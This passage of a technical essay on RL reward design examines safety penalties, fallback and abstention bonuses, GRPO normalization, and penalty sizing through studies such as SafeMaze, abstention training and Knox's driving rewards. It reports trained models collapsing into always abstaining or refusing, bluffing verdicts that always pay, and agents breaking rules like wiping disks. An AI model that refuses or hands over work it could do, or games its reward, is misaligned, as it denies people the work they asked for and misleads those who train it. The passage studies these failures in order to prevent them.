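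A bonus for safe outputs and a penalty for unsafe ones also stop being equivalent if the designer transforms the total reward. If rewards can't go below zero, a penalty gives 0 both to a failed attempt that wipes the disk and to one that only misspells a directory, while a bonus still separates them. If the safety term multiplies the correctness reward, factors of 1.5 for safe outputs and 1 for unsafe ones have a different effect from factors of 1 and 0.5. A forbidden shortcut that completes the task earns two thirds as much as a clean solution with the first pair and half as much with the second.

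### When every answer is wrong

Now suppose all eight answers fail. Seven are unlisted errors, and one wipes the disk. Correctness alone gives every answer 0 and produces no update. Add a safety term with combined weight $w = \beta + \lambda$, and leave out the constant $\beta$:

$$\mu = -\frac{w}{8} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(w/8)^2 + (7w/8)^2}{8}} = \frac{w\sqrt{7}}{8}$$

$$A_{\text{unlisted}} = \frac{w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx +0.38 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{listed}} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

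Training now makes seven wrong answers more likely, however harmful each of them is.

Making the safety term smaller doesn't help here, because $w$ cancels out of both advantages. A weight of 0.01 gives the same result as a weight of 10. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, so its advantages are $+w/8$ and $-7w/8$, and a smaller weight does reduce the problem.

These groups are common on hard prompts. If the model gets a prompt right one time in twenty and the list covers 10% of its errors, about 38% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and at least one listed output. In a model with a separate score for every output, an update from such a group raises the scores of the unlisted errors in it and leaves the correct answer's score unchanged. If one output is listed and the other seven are the same common mistake, the correct answer becomes less likely. Groups that contain a correct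 answer make it more likely, so the net effect depends on how often each kind of group occurs.

Rewarding only a fallback reverses the signs. If one answer is a handover that receives a bonus and the other seven are errors that receive nothing, the handover gets +2.65 and each error gets −0.38. The designer wants this on a prompt that the model can't solve, but the model may also start handing over tasks it could have learned to do.

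### The price of a fallback

Let a correct answer earn 1, a fallback earn $c$ and an error earn 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$, so attempting pays only if

$$p > c$$

Many designs instead give 0 for abstaining and subtract $k$ for an error. An attempt then earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The two rules are equivalent, because adding $k$ to all three rewards and dividing by $1+k$ turns them into 1 for success, $k/(1+k)$ for a fallback and 0 for an error. An attempt therefore has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when its chance of success is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

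The plain composite reward sets no such threshold for unlisted errors, because an unlisted error and a fallback both earn $\beta$. Only the risk of a listed output discourages an attempt. If that risk is $q$, attempting has the higher expected reward when $p > (\beta+\lambda)\,q$. In the hard prompt above, $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 9.5%, so falling back is better once $\beta + \lambda$ exceeds about 0.53. The other 85.5% of attempts end in unlisted errors, which affect the comparison only because they aren't successes.

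These thresholds compare average rewards, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which distorts the averages. In a group with one attempt and seven fallbacks, the attempt gets +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, for any $c$ between 0 and 1. Its average advantage is positive only if $p$ exceeds one half. So once fallbacks dominate, a model that succeeds 30% of the time learns to attempt less, even at $c = 0.1$.

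### A maze with a reachable goal

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice in SafeMaze, where a small neural network with 4 million parameters steers through a 15-by-15 grid. Reaching the goal within 50 steps is a success and earns 1. Walking to a safe square, along a passage that is always clear, is a fallback and earns $c$. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error and earns 0. The goal is reachable within 50 steps in every maze, so a perfect policy would never need the safe square.

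At $c = 0.4$, GRPO drove the network to the safe square in 100% of episodes within a few updates, and it stopped solving mazes. The same happened with RLOO, a similar method that compares each output with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the spread. Arora and colleagues then varied $c$ under RLOO:

| Fallback reward $c$ | Result under RLOO |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The fallback disappears, and the error rate stays high |
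| 0.2 | Some success survives but soon stops improving, and fallbacks remain the most common outcome |
| 0.3 and above | The network always falls back |

The starting network succeeded about 20% of the time, so the boundary roughly matches the threshold. The threshold depends on the network's current chance of success, not its chance after more training. A reward of 0.4 for the safe square was far below the 1 available at the goal, but well above what the network could expect to earn by trying for the goal at that stage.

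The threshold explains why the network started falling back. The reason it never recovered is that the gradient vanishes. Write $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ for the probabilities of success, fallback and error, and $g_S$, $g_F$ and $g_E$ for the gradients of their logarithms. The gradient of the average reward is $p_S g_S + c\,p_F g_F$. The three probabilities always sum to 1, which forces $p_S g_S + p_F g_F + p_E g_E = 0$. Substituting for $p_F g_F$ gives

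$$\nabla J = (1-c)\,p_S\, g_S - c\,p_E\, g_E$$

As the fallback's probability approaches 1, $p_S$ and $p_E$ approach 0, and the whole gradient shrinks with them. This proof covers only the exact gradient, but estimates from sampled groups have a similar problem. At a fallback rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain only fallbacks and produce no update. Adding an entropy bonus didn't help, as every strength the researchers tried drove success to zero.

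Their remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with a sum of logarithms:

$$J_{\text{log}} = (1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

The gradient of $\log p_S$ is $g_S$, without the factor $p_S$ in front. A rare success therefore counts for more, and the push toward success survives even when the model nearly always falls back. In a group of $N$ outputs with $N_S$ successes and $N_F$ fallbacks, the method scores each output as follows, then subtracts the group average:

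- **Success:** $\dfrac{1-c}{N_S} + \dfrac{c}{N_S+N_F}$
- **Fallback:** $\dfrac{c}{N_S+N_F}$
- **Error:** 0

(The implementation also adds a small constant to the denominators, to reduce noise.)

In a group with two successes, two fallbacks and four errors, at $c = 0.4$, ordinary rewards average 0.35, so the fallbacks are above average and training reinforces them. GracefulRL's scores are 0.4 for a success, 0.1 for a fallback and 0 for an error. The group average is then 0.125, so the fallbacks are slightly below average. As long as the group contains a success, GracefulRL's formula reinforces fallbacks only while the combined share of successes and fallbacks is below $c$, so training first turns errors into fallbacks and then fallbacks into successes.

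When a group contains no successes, the formula always favors fallbacks over errors. This helps explain why GracefulRL collapsed on SafeMaze at $c = 0.8$ with 16 or 32 outputs per group. With 64 outputs, which are more likely to include a success, it kept solving some mazes.

The logarithms also change which behavior is optimal. If every attempt at a prompt has the same chance of success $p$, below $c$, the ordinary reward is highest when the model never attempts it. The logarithmic objective is highest when the model attempts it in a share $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of its outputs. At $c = 0.4$ and $p = 0.05$, the model would attempt it 63% of the time and be wrong in 60% of all outputs. In practice, the groups without successes push the model toward more caution, but a designer who wants it never to attempt hopeless prompts should know that this behavior doesn't maximize the objective.

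Arora and colleagues then trained language models to answer competition mathematics problems or say "I don't know." They trained one model at five values of $c$, from 0 to 0.8, and added a sentence to each prompt to indicate how cautious to be. On AIME, a difficult high-school competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was wrong 79.1% of the time at the least cautious setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

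That is a large improvement, but the 3.1-point loss amounts to at least a seventh of the correct answers, since an error rate of 79.1% leaves at most 20.9% correct. The figures also imply that, with the cautious setting, the model abstained at least 73% of the time and at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. At $c = 0.8$ the ordinary threshold would justify answering only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so the model was still guessing more than that threshold allows.

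Ordinary training with RLOO did much worse. At $c = 0.4$, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% abstention at the same value. The researchers also tried keeping the fallback reward at a fixed fraction of the model's running success rate, but the larger model eventually stopped abstaining. It had abstained on up to about 30% of its training attempts before stopping abruptly around step 850, and its error rate reached about 57%.

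### Success rates that rise during training

The threshold would be more useful if a designer could check it before training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether a designer can, using rewards for something no checker has verified.

One of their tasks is to say whether a Python function is correct. A model that answers "buggy" has to supply a counterexample, and a program can confirm it. Tests can't prove the answer "correct," so the reward pays a fixed amount $b$ for it on any function. On a buggy function this answer is a bluff, and it always pays. A valid counterexample earns $r$, and an invalid one earns nothing. If the model's counterexamples are valid with probability $p$, finding the bug pays better than bluffing when

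$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

This is the fallback threshold with $c = b/r$, except that the guaranteed reward goes to an answer the designer doesn't want, just as a safe bonus can go to an unlisted error.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before training models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on Python functions, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics. They used GRPO without dividing by the spread. They define collapse as giving an honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant test items. No run above the threshold collapsed, but most runs well below it did. They note that dividing by the spread moves the threshold. For one of their models, which had $p = 0.77$, it would fall to $r = b$. This fits the one-half rule for a lone attempt, because a model with $p$ above one half gains from attempting as soon as the reward for a success exceeds the reward for the bluff.

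The mathematics runs used the familiar abstention reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-k$ for a wrong answer. The starting model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty is $0.701/0.299 \approx 2.34$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Behavior after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the critical value) | Abstains on 1% and 3% of test problems in two runs |
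| 1.88 (0.8 times) | Abstains on 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | Still answers 94% |
| 9.4 (four times) | Abstains on 99% or more in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained on every problem, including those the starting model had solved in all eight samples. At low penalties, it kept answering most of the problems it usually got wrong. A model that applied the threshold separately to each problem would do neither. In these runs, the average success rate determined whether the model answered or abstained on nearly all problems at once, so a designer can't count on rewarding a safe fallback to make a model cautious only where it is likely to be wrong.

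The run at 1.25 times the critical value survived because the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps, before it had stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the guaranteed reward crowding out attempts and the attempts getting better. To test this explanation, they trained some models with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, as often as the starting model would have earned the reward, so better answers earned nothing extra. In nine matched pairs of logic-puzzle runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a real checker, five survived and two ended between survival and collapse.

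A designer can use the race by changing the payments during training. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on a reward that paid only for valid proofs, which raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a payment ratio of 0.92, which would have put the original model below the threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When they used that ratio from the start, the same model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47% by the end. With a fallback bonus, the designer would similarly train with little or no payment for abstaining, measure the success rate, and then raise $c$ to a level below that rate. They didn't test this, but it follows from the same comparison.

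Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused problems. At $pr/b = 3$, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy, up from 20% and 26% before training, although those verdicts earned no reward. Rewarding the models for finding bugs in faulty programs had made them report bugs in correct ones too. A large bonus for refusing harmful requests might similarly increase refusals of harmless ones, even if those refusals earn no reward.

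### Different outputs, same advantage

Even when each reward is sensible, adding them together can hide what an output did well. Suppose an output earns 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being safe, and the trainer samples two outputs, the first of which is wrong and unsafe. If the second is correct and safe, the totals are 0 and 2. If the second is wrong but safe, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO divides by the spread of the totals in each group, so the second output gets the same advantage whether it is correct or wrong.

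In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe this loss of information and propose normalizing each reward separately within the group before adding them. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch. In the two-output example, the advantages for totals of 0 and 2 are then twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1.

GDPO applies the weights after normalizing, which is useful for safety terms. In the group of seven unlisted errors and one wiped disk, a safety weight of 0.1 gives each error an advantage of +0.04 and the wiped disk −0.26 before the batch step. GRPO gives them +0.38 and −2.65 at any weight. The seven errors still get a positive advantage under GDPO, but the designer can make it small compared with the updates from other prompts.

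The two rewards can still cancel. If one output is correct but unsafe and the other is wrong but safe, equal weights give both an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues mention a three-output group with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as a case where GDPO keeps a signal, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards sum to zero for every output.

In their experiments, separate normalization gave modest gains on calling software tools and larger ones on mathematics:

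| Task and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B: average accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

In the mathematics task, a second reward gave 1 point for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, correct or not. Both methods learned to keep answers short within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered most of the lost accuracy, but GRPO didn't. The comparison with safety is imperfect, because shorter reasoning interferes with mathematics more directly than avoiding a disk wipe interferes with deleting logs. But avoiding a short list of prohibited actions, like keeping an answer short, is much easier than being correct,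 and that kind of imbalance caused the drop in correctness.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference. The cancellation in GRPO can't fully explain this insensitivity, because GDPO showed it too. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. They got better results with a form of gating that gave the length reward only when the answer was correct.

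Removing the division by the spread, as Dr. GRPO does, isn't a safe general fix either. On the tool-calling task, a model trained this way averaged 29.3% accuracy, close to GRPO's, but produced the correct format 0% of the time. This result comes from one task and one small model, but it is a reason to test Dr. GRPO before relying on it to control a safety term.

A judge model can dilute the correctness reward in another way, by giving credit to outputs that failed the verifier. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, train a model to write small software tools from four worked examples. Each tool consists of Python code and a description of how to call it. The reward has these parts:

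- **Test score:** the share of 16 unseen questions that an evaluator model answers correctly with the tool, from 0 to 1.
- **Format:** 0.5 if the code and the description are consistent.
- **Judge score:** a language model's rating of the tool's quality, from 0 to 1, halved if the code and the description disagree and replaced by −0.5 if the code has a syntax error.

The judge score doesn't depend on the test score. If the parts have equal weight, a tool that fails all 16 questions but gets a rating of 0.9 receives a total reward of 1.4, while a tool that answers 4 of the 16 and gets a rating of 0.3 receives 1.05. Tam and colleagues keep the judge score separate, with its own coefficient, so that the training algorithm doesn't have to merge it with the test results. But the judge score still adds reward for tools that don't work.

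The researchers' 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.9% on kinds of problems it hadn't trained on, against 76.5% for the best competing method. We can't tell from that score whether the judge's credit for failed tools helped or hurt. The researchers were stricter about another loophole. The evaluator earns credit only for answers it gets through a successful call to the tool. Otherwise, it could work out the answer in text, and the model could be rewarded for a useless tool.

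### What a bonus can add

The best argument for extra reward is that it can teach something useful when every answer in a group fails. If a tool-writing model's first attempts all fail, the format reward and the judge can still teach it that its code should at least run and match its description. Similarly, rewarding the model for handing over a log-file prompt it can't solve teaches it to ask for help.

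A fallback reward can even increase success. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. Clearing the board is a success, and surviving without clearing it is a fallback. Without a fallback reward, the model cleared 67.4% of 500 test boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With GracefulRL at $c = 0.5$, it cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. The model trained without the fallback reward made most of its errors late in the game, when a reckless move was its only remaining way to earn a reward. Arora and colleagues suspect that learning to survive leads the model to positions where the board is easier to clear. Not every setting helped. At $c = 0.25$, success was 66.0%, slightly lower than without the fallback reward, and RLOO at $c = 0.5$ again collapsed to constant fallback.

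There is a kind of extra reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

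where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel when the steps are added up, and the total is $\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$. If the final state has a potential of zero, every possible episode from the same start gets the same total, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

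In one example, an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving toward a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential-based reward, it would have lost whatever it had earned by approaching the goal when it rode away again. Similarly, an agent managing log files could earn 0.3 for making a backup, lose 0.3 for deleting it, and give up any remaining potential at the end of the task. It would then gain nothing by repeatedly making and deleting backups.

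This guarantee is of little use in GRPO, though. GRPO adds up an output's rewards and compares only the totals. A potential-based term with a final potential of zero adds the same amount to every total in the group, so it doesn't change the advantages. Such a term can speed up learning in algorithms that assign credit to individual steps, but it can't distinguish between eight failed answers in GRPO. Rewarding the backup's existence at the end would distinguish between them, but it could also make a backup without any cleanup the highest-reward outcome on a hard prompt.

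Even if a reward for safe outputs preserves the best policy, training may not find that policy. On SafeMaze, a fallback reward of 0.4 left the best policy unchanged because the goal was always reachable and gave a reward of 1, but training still produced a network that never went to the goal.

For the log-file prompt, where three of eight answers are correct, a reward of 0.2 for handing over is below the model's current success rate of 37.5%. On a prompt that the model solves one time in twenty, the same reward makes handing over the better choice, which is probably what the designer wants. The abstention runs give reason to doubt that the model would treat the two prompts differently, so the designer should track the handover rate on prompts that the starting model could already solve. If that rate rises, the reward is too high or was introduced too early.

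## Setting the size of the penalty

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between safety and task success. If a correct answer earns 1 and a listed unsafe output, such as wiping a disk, loses $\lambda$, a model that gives $\lambda$ more correct answers and wipes one more disk earns the same total reward. A designer who picks $\lambda = 2$ because training looked stable has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that two correct answers make up for one wiped disk.

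### Reading the accepted accident rate off a reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give a method for working out which accident rate a reward accepts. It compares three outcomes: doing nothing, attempting the task and succeeding, and attempting it and having an accident. If $G$ is the total reward for each outcome, the designer solves for the success probability $p$ at which an attempt is worth exactly as much as doing nothing:

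$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The reward favors attempting the task whenever the chance of success is above $p$, so it tolerates accidents in up to $1-p$ of attempts.

One of their worked cases is a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 per time step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for getting across. A car that never moves uses up the 20-second limit, which is 100 steps, and loses 1. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway across gives $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$. So

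$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

Under this reward, crossing scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one attempt in six (16.5%). The crossing is about 20 meters long, so at the break-even point the car has a collision every 0.11 km. The small time penalty for waiting also affects the break-even crash rate, more than doubling it from 7.3% to 16.5%.

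Knox and colleagues could estimate these totals for nine published driving rewards. Seven of them ranked a trip that ends in a crash halfway above leaving the car parked. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, the car earns 1 per meter of progress and loses 0.00002 for total collision damage, so a fiftieth of a millimeter of driving pays for the damage. The strictest of the nine accepted a collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. For the intersection reward to match those drivers, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. (The comparison is rough, because an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road.)

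The same calculation works for the log-file prompt. If handing over earns 0, a correct answer 1 and a listed unsafe output $-\lambda$, attempting the task earns more on average than handing over as long as the model wipes fewer than one disk for every $\lambda$ correct answers. (With a safe bonus for every unlisted output, $\beta + \lambda$ takes the place of $\lambda$.) At $\lambda = 1$, the break-even rate is one wiped disk per successful cleanup. Lowering it to one per 10,000 successful cleanups requires $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

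All eight driving projects that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead, and note that governments already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a cleanup saves an engineer $5 of work and restoring a disk costs $20,000, then the penalty $\lambda$ should be 4,000. That number reasonably reflects what the designer wants, but GRPO can't make use of a penalty that large.

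### The smallest penalty that makes safe actions better

A penalty can also be too small to change which action is best. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large the penalty must be for an agent that acts step by step, such as a robot that must not fall over.

The setting is deterministic, so each action has one possible result. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ per step, and a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The engineer specifies which states are unsafe. An agent that enters one stays there and loses $C$ at every later step. Some other states are irrecoverable, meaning that no harm has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to it, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. The key assumption is that harm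 follows within $H$ steps of entering such a state.

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, the agent earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then loses $C$ forever. At worst, an agent that stays safe earns $r_{\min}$ forever. Adding up the discounted rewards and multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$, the safe action is better whenever

$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C < r_{\min}$$

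which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, this is $C > \gamma^{-H} - 1$. With a discount factor of 0.99:

| Steps until harm | Weight of a reward at that time | Smallest $C$, per step | Same penalty as one charge, $C/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |

The last column is the one to compare with other reward designs, because most charge for a violation once. When harm takes 10 steps to arrive, the agent can first collect at most 9.56 in discounted reward, which a charge of 10.6 at step 10 just cancels. When harm takes 100 steps, the agent can collect more and discounting reduces the charge by almost two thirds, so the charge has to be sixteen times larger. The bound keeps growing exponentially with the delay, and at 500 steps the per-step penalty $C$ must exceed 151.

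The engineer has to name every state that counts as harm, but doesn't have to know which states are irrecoverable, since the agent can find those by predicting ahead. If the set of harmful states leaves one out, the agent incurs no penalty $C$ for entering it, and the bound gives no protection against it at any value of $C$. In the log-file task, the set would have to include the state in which three-week-old logs have disappeared.

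Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm based on the bound on four simulated robots. The algorithm learns a model of the robot's movement, predicts 10 steps ahead, and calculates $C$ from the rewards observed so far. It had a fraction of the safety violations of the model-free methods they compared it with, and its performance was similar or better. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values reduced violations further but slowed learning. The formal guarantee doesn't carry over to the tested algorithm, because it averages the predictions of several models, while the theorem requires using the most pessimistic one, which harmed exploration when they tried it.

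The guarantee also requires outcomes to be certain. When they are random, no finite penalty makes every riskier action worse than every safer one, because a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a small enough increase in risk. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but its formula doesn't work. It divides by $q\gamma^H - p$, where $p$ is the risk that makes an action unacceptable and $q$ is the smallest chance that such an action causes harm within $H$ steps. They note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so the divisor is negative, and for rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty satisfies the original inequality. When outcomes are random, a designer therefore has to choose an acceptable risk, as in the driving calculation.

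When a reward scores whole outputs, the bound is simpler. The best a listed unsafe output can earn is $1 - \lambda$, by completing the task through a forbidden shortcut, and the worst an unlisted output can earn is $\beta$. Every listed output ranks below every unlisted one if

$$\beta + \lambda > 1$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and no bonus, deleting the right logs after opening the disk to every user earns the same reward as misspelling the directory. With a penalty of 0.5, deleting the logs this way would earn more than the misspelling.

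### The largest penalty a group can use

GRPO puts an upper limit on useful penalties, because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. For the eight answers to the log-file prompt, three correct, four unlisted errors and one wiped disk, the advantages at any $\lambda$ are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{5+\lambda}{D} \qquad A_{\text{unlisted}} = \frac{\lambda-3}{D} \qquad A_{\text{listed}} = -\frac{7\lambda+3}{D}$$

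where $D = \sqrt{7\lambda^2 + 6\lambda + 15}$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Correct | Unlisted error | Listed unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| 2 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −2.29 |
| 3 | +0.82 | 0 | −2.45 |
| 10 | +0.54 | +0.25 | −2.62 |
| 100 | +0.40 | +0.37 | −2.65 |

At $\lambda = 3$, GRPO stops discouraging the four unlisted errors. Above 3, it makes them more likely, even though the group contains three correct answers. Raising the penalty from 3 to 100 strengthens the push against wiping the disk by only 8%, but shrinks the gap in advantage between a correct answer and an unlisted error from 0.82 to 0.03.

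The push against a single listed output in a group of $G$ can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. Some trainers impose a further limit. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) trains a model to write social media posts and clips every advantage to between −3 and +3, which only matters here in groups of more than ten.

An unlisted error scores above the group average when $\lambda$ times the number of listed errors exceeds the number of correct answers. Leaving out the division by the spread, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't change this condition, but it lets the size of the update grow with $\lambda$, so one wiped disk at $\lambda = 100$ can dominate a batch. Averaged over many groups without the division, the limit on $\lambda$ is the ratio of correct answers to listed errors. For a model with 40% correct answers and 6% listed errors, that is about 6.7. This limit rises as listed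 errors become rarer, but in any group that contains one, the condition still depends on that group's own counts.

When an output matches several entries, the penalties add up and can exceed the limit without anyone noticing. A command that matches three entries and loses 1 for each has an effective $\lambda$ of 3, the value at which the log-file group stops correcting ordinary errors.

For this group, the usable range of $\lambda$ is therefore between 1 and 3, far below the penalty of 4,000 based on the cost of restoring a disk. Normalizing correctness and safety separately, as GDPO does, removes the conflict between their scales, but it also cancels out $\lambda$. The weight $w$ on the normalized safety term then sets the trade-off between correctness and safety. In the same group, the unlisted errors get $-0.77 + 0.38w$, so training still starts to reinforce them once $w$ exceeds about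 2.

### What happened in a sweep

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, tried eight penalty sizes on a language model. Their method isn't reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of existing responses, with a label for which one is more helpful and labels for which are unsafe. The underlying objective has a familiar form, though: a helpfulness reward, minus $C$ for an unsafe response, minus a charge for drifting from a reference model. Compare an unsafe response $u$ with a safe response $v$ to the same prompt. If $\kappa$ is the weight on drift, the best policy for this objective gives them the odds

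$$\frac{\pi^*(u)}{\pi^*(v)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\; e^{(r(u) - r(v) - C)/\kappa}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $r$ is the helpfulness reward. The penalty divides the odds of an unsafe response, relative to a safe one, by $e^{C/\kappa}$. A designer could use this to choose a size. Dividing the odds by a further 1,000 takes $C \approx 6.9\kappa$.

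The model had half a billion parameters, and the penalties ranged from 5 to 50. Small penalties left it helpful but only slightly safer. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. At 40 and above, the model became less helpful without becoming safer.

The formula doesn't predict this decline. At $\kappa = 0.1$, a common setting for this kind of training, a penalty of 5 would already divide the odds of an unsafe response by $e^{50}$, so the ideal policy hardly changes across the sweep. The decline must therefore come from the training process, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that large penalties make the gradients explode or vanish. Before training, they also swap the labels in a pair if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, and drop the pair if both are unsafe. The swap gives the same ranking as a very large penalty, without putting a large number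 into the loss.

The value of 30 won't transfer to another reward because it depends on the scale of the helpfulness scores. It also comes from a single small model judged by automated scorers. The useful result is that a larger penalty can reduce helpfulness without improving safety.

### When avoiding the penalty becomes the task

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that, under a realistic collision penalty, a car that still drives badly may correctly learn that it shouldn't drive at all, and then never improve. The maze network that settled on the safe square failed in the same way. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

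The trap is clearest when nothing else in the reward encourages the agent to act, as in the penalty-only runs that Li and Shi saw collapse. The model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, was proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and lost points for steps that caused an error. With an added credit for useful steps, one of three runs fully avoided collapse, but the other two still collapsed. No runs collapsed under the three rewards that contained no penalty.

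Even with an outcome reward, doing nothing can score higher than attempting the task if the penalty is large compared with what the agent can earn. For an agent that rarely succeeds and often breaks rules, even a small penalty per violation can be too large. Li and Shi's outcome-only model had a 12.2% success rate on TerminalBench and averaged 3.71 violations per episode. If a reward subtracted $\lambda$ for each violation, that behavior would earn $0.122 - 3.71\lambda$ on average, so doing nothing would be better at any $\lambda$ above 0.033.

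Yet the model they trained with a penalty didn't become passive. It took about 13 productive actions per episode, against about 4 for the outcome-only model. It committed 0.66 violations per episode, or about one for every 20 productive actions, while the outcome-only model committed nearly one for each productive action. Their method differs from the plain sum in ways that may explain this. It normalizes the penalty separately and applies it to the offending command, and it also gives credit for compliant actions. The credit may account for part of the extra activity, as Li and Shi acknowledge for a similar increase in a bug-fixing experiment.

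The penalty prevented about 3 violations per episode, while success fell by 2.5 percentage points. If that drop is real, the penalty prevented about 120 violations for each success lost. But the drop is within the noise, so the true drop could be zero or several times larger.

### Four rules for a penalty that leaves the agent working

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalize a specific action that a program can check, and never the absence of progress.
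2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the model sometimes produces the compliant action, and use a check that it can't game.

The first rule is sound in their example, because a penalty for unproductive steps disappears if the agent takes no steps. But they extend it to all omissions, which is too strict. The psychiatric-intake reward penalizes skipping a critical question, and a silent interviewer skips every question, so doing nothing makes that penalty more likely. A designer should ask whether the agent can escape the penalty by stopping. If it can't, penalizing an omission doesn't encourage the agent to do nothing.

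Customer service shows a limit of the first two rules. On τ-bench, which simulates airline support, Li and Shi tried generic workflow rules of the kind that had worked on file operations, such as confirming before making a call. Within a few training iterations, the model stopped making the risky calls. It kept making them when the rules came from the airline's own policy, such as not modifying a basic-economy booking. But training with these policy rules raised the average reward only from 0.10 to 0.35, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for training on outcomes alone. The rules could exclude forbidden changes but didn't indicate which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

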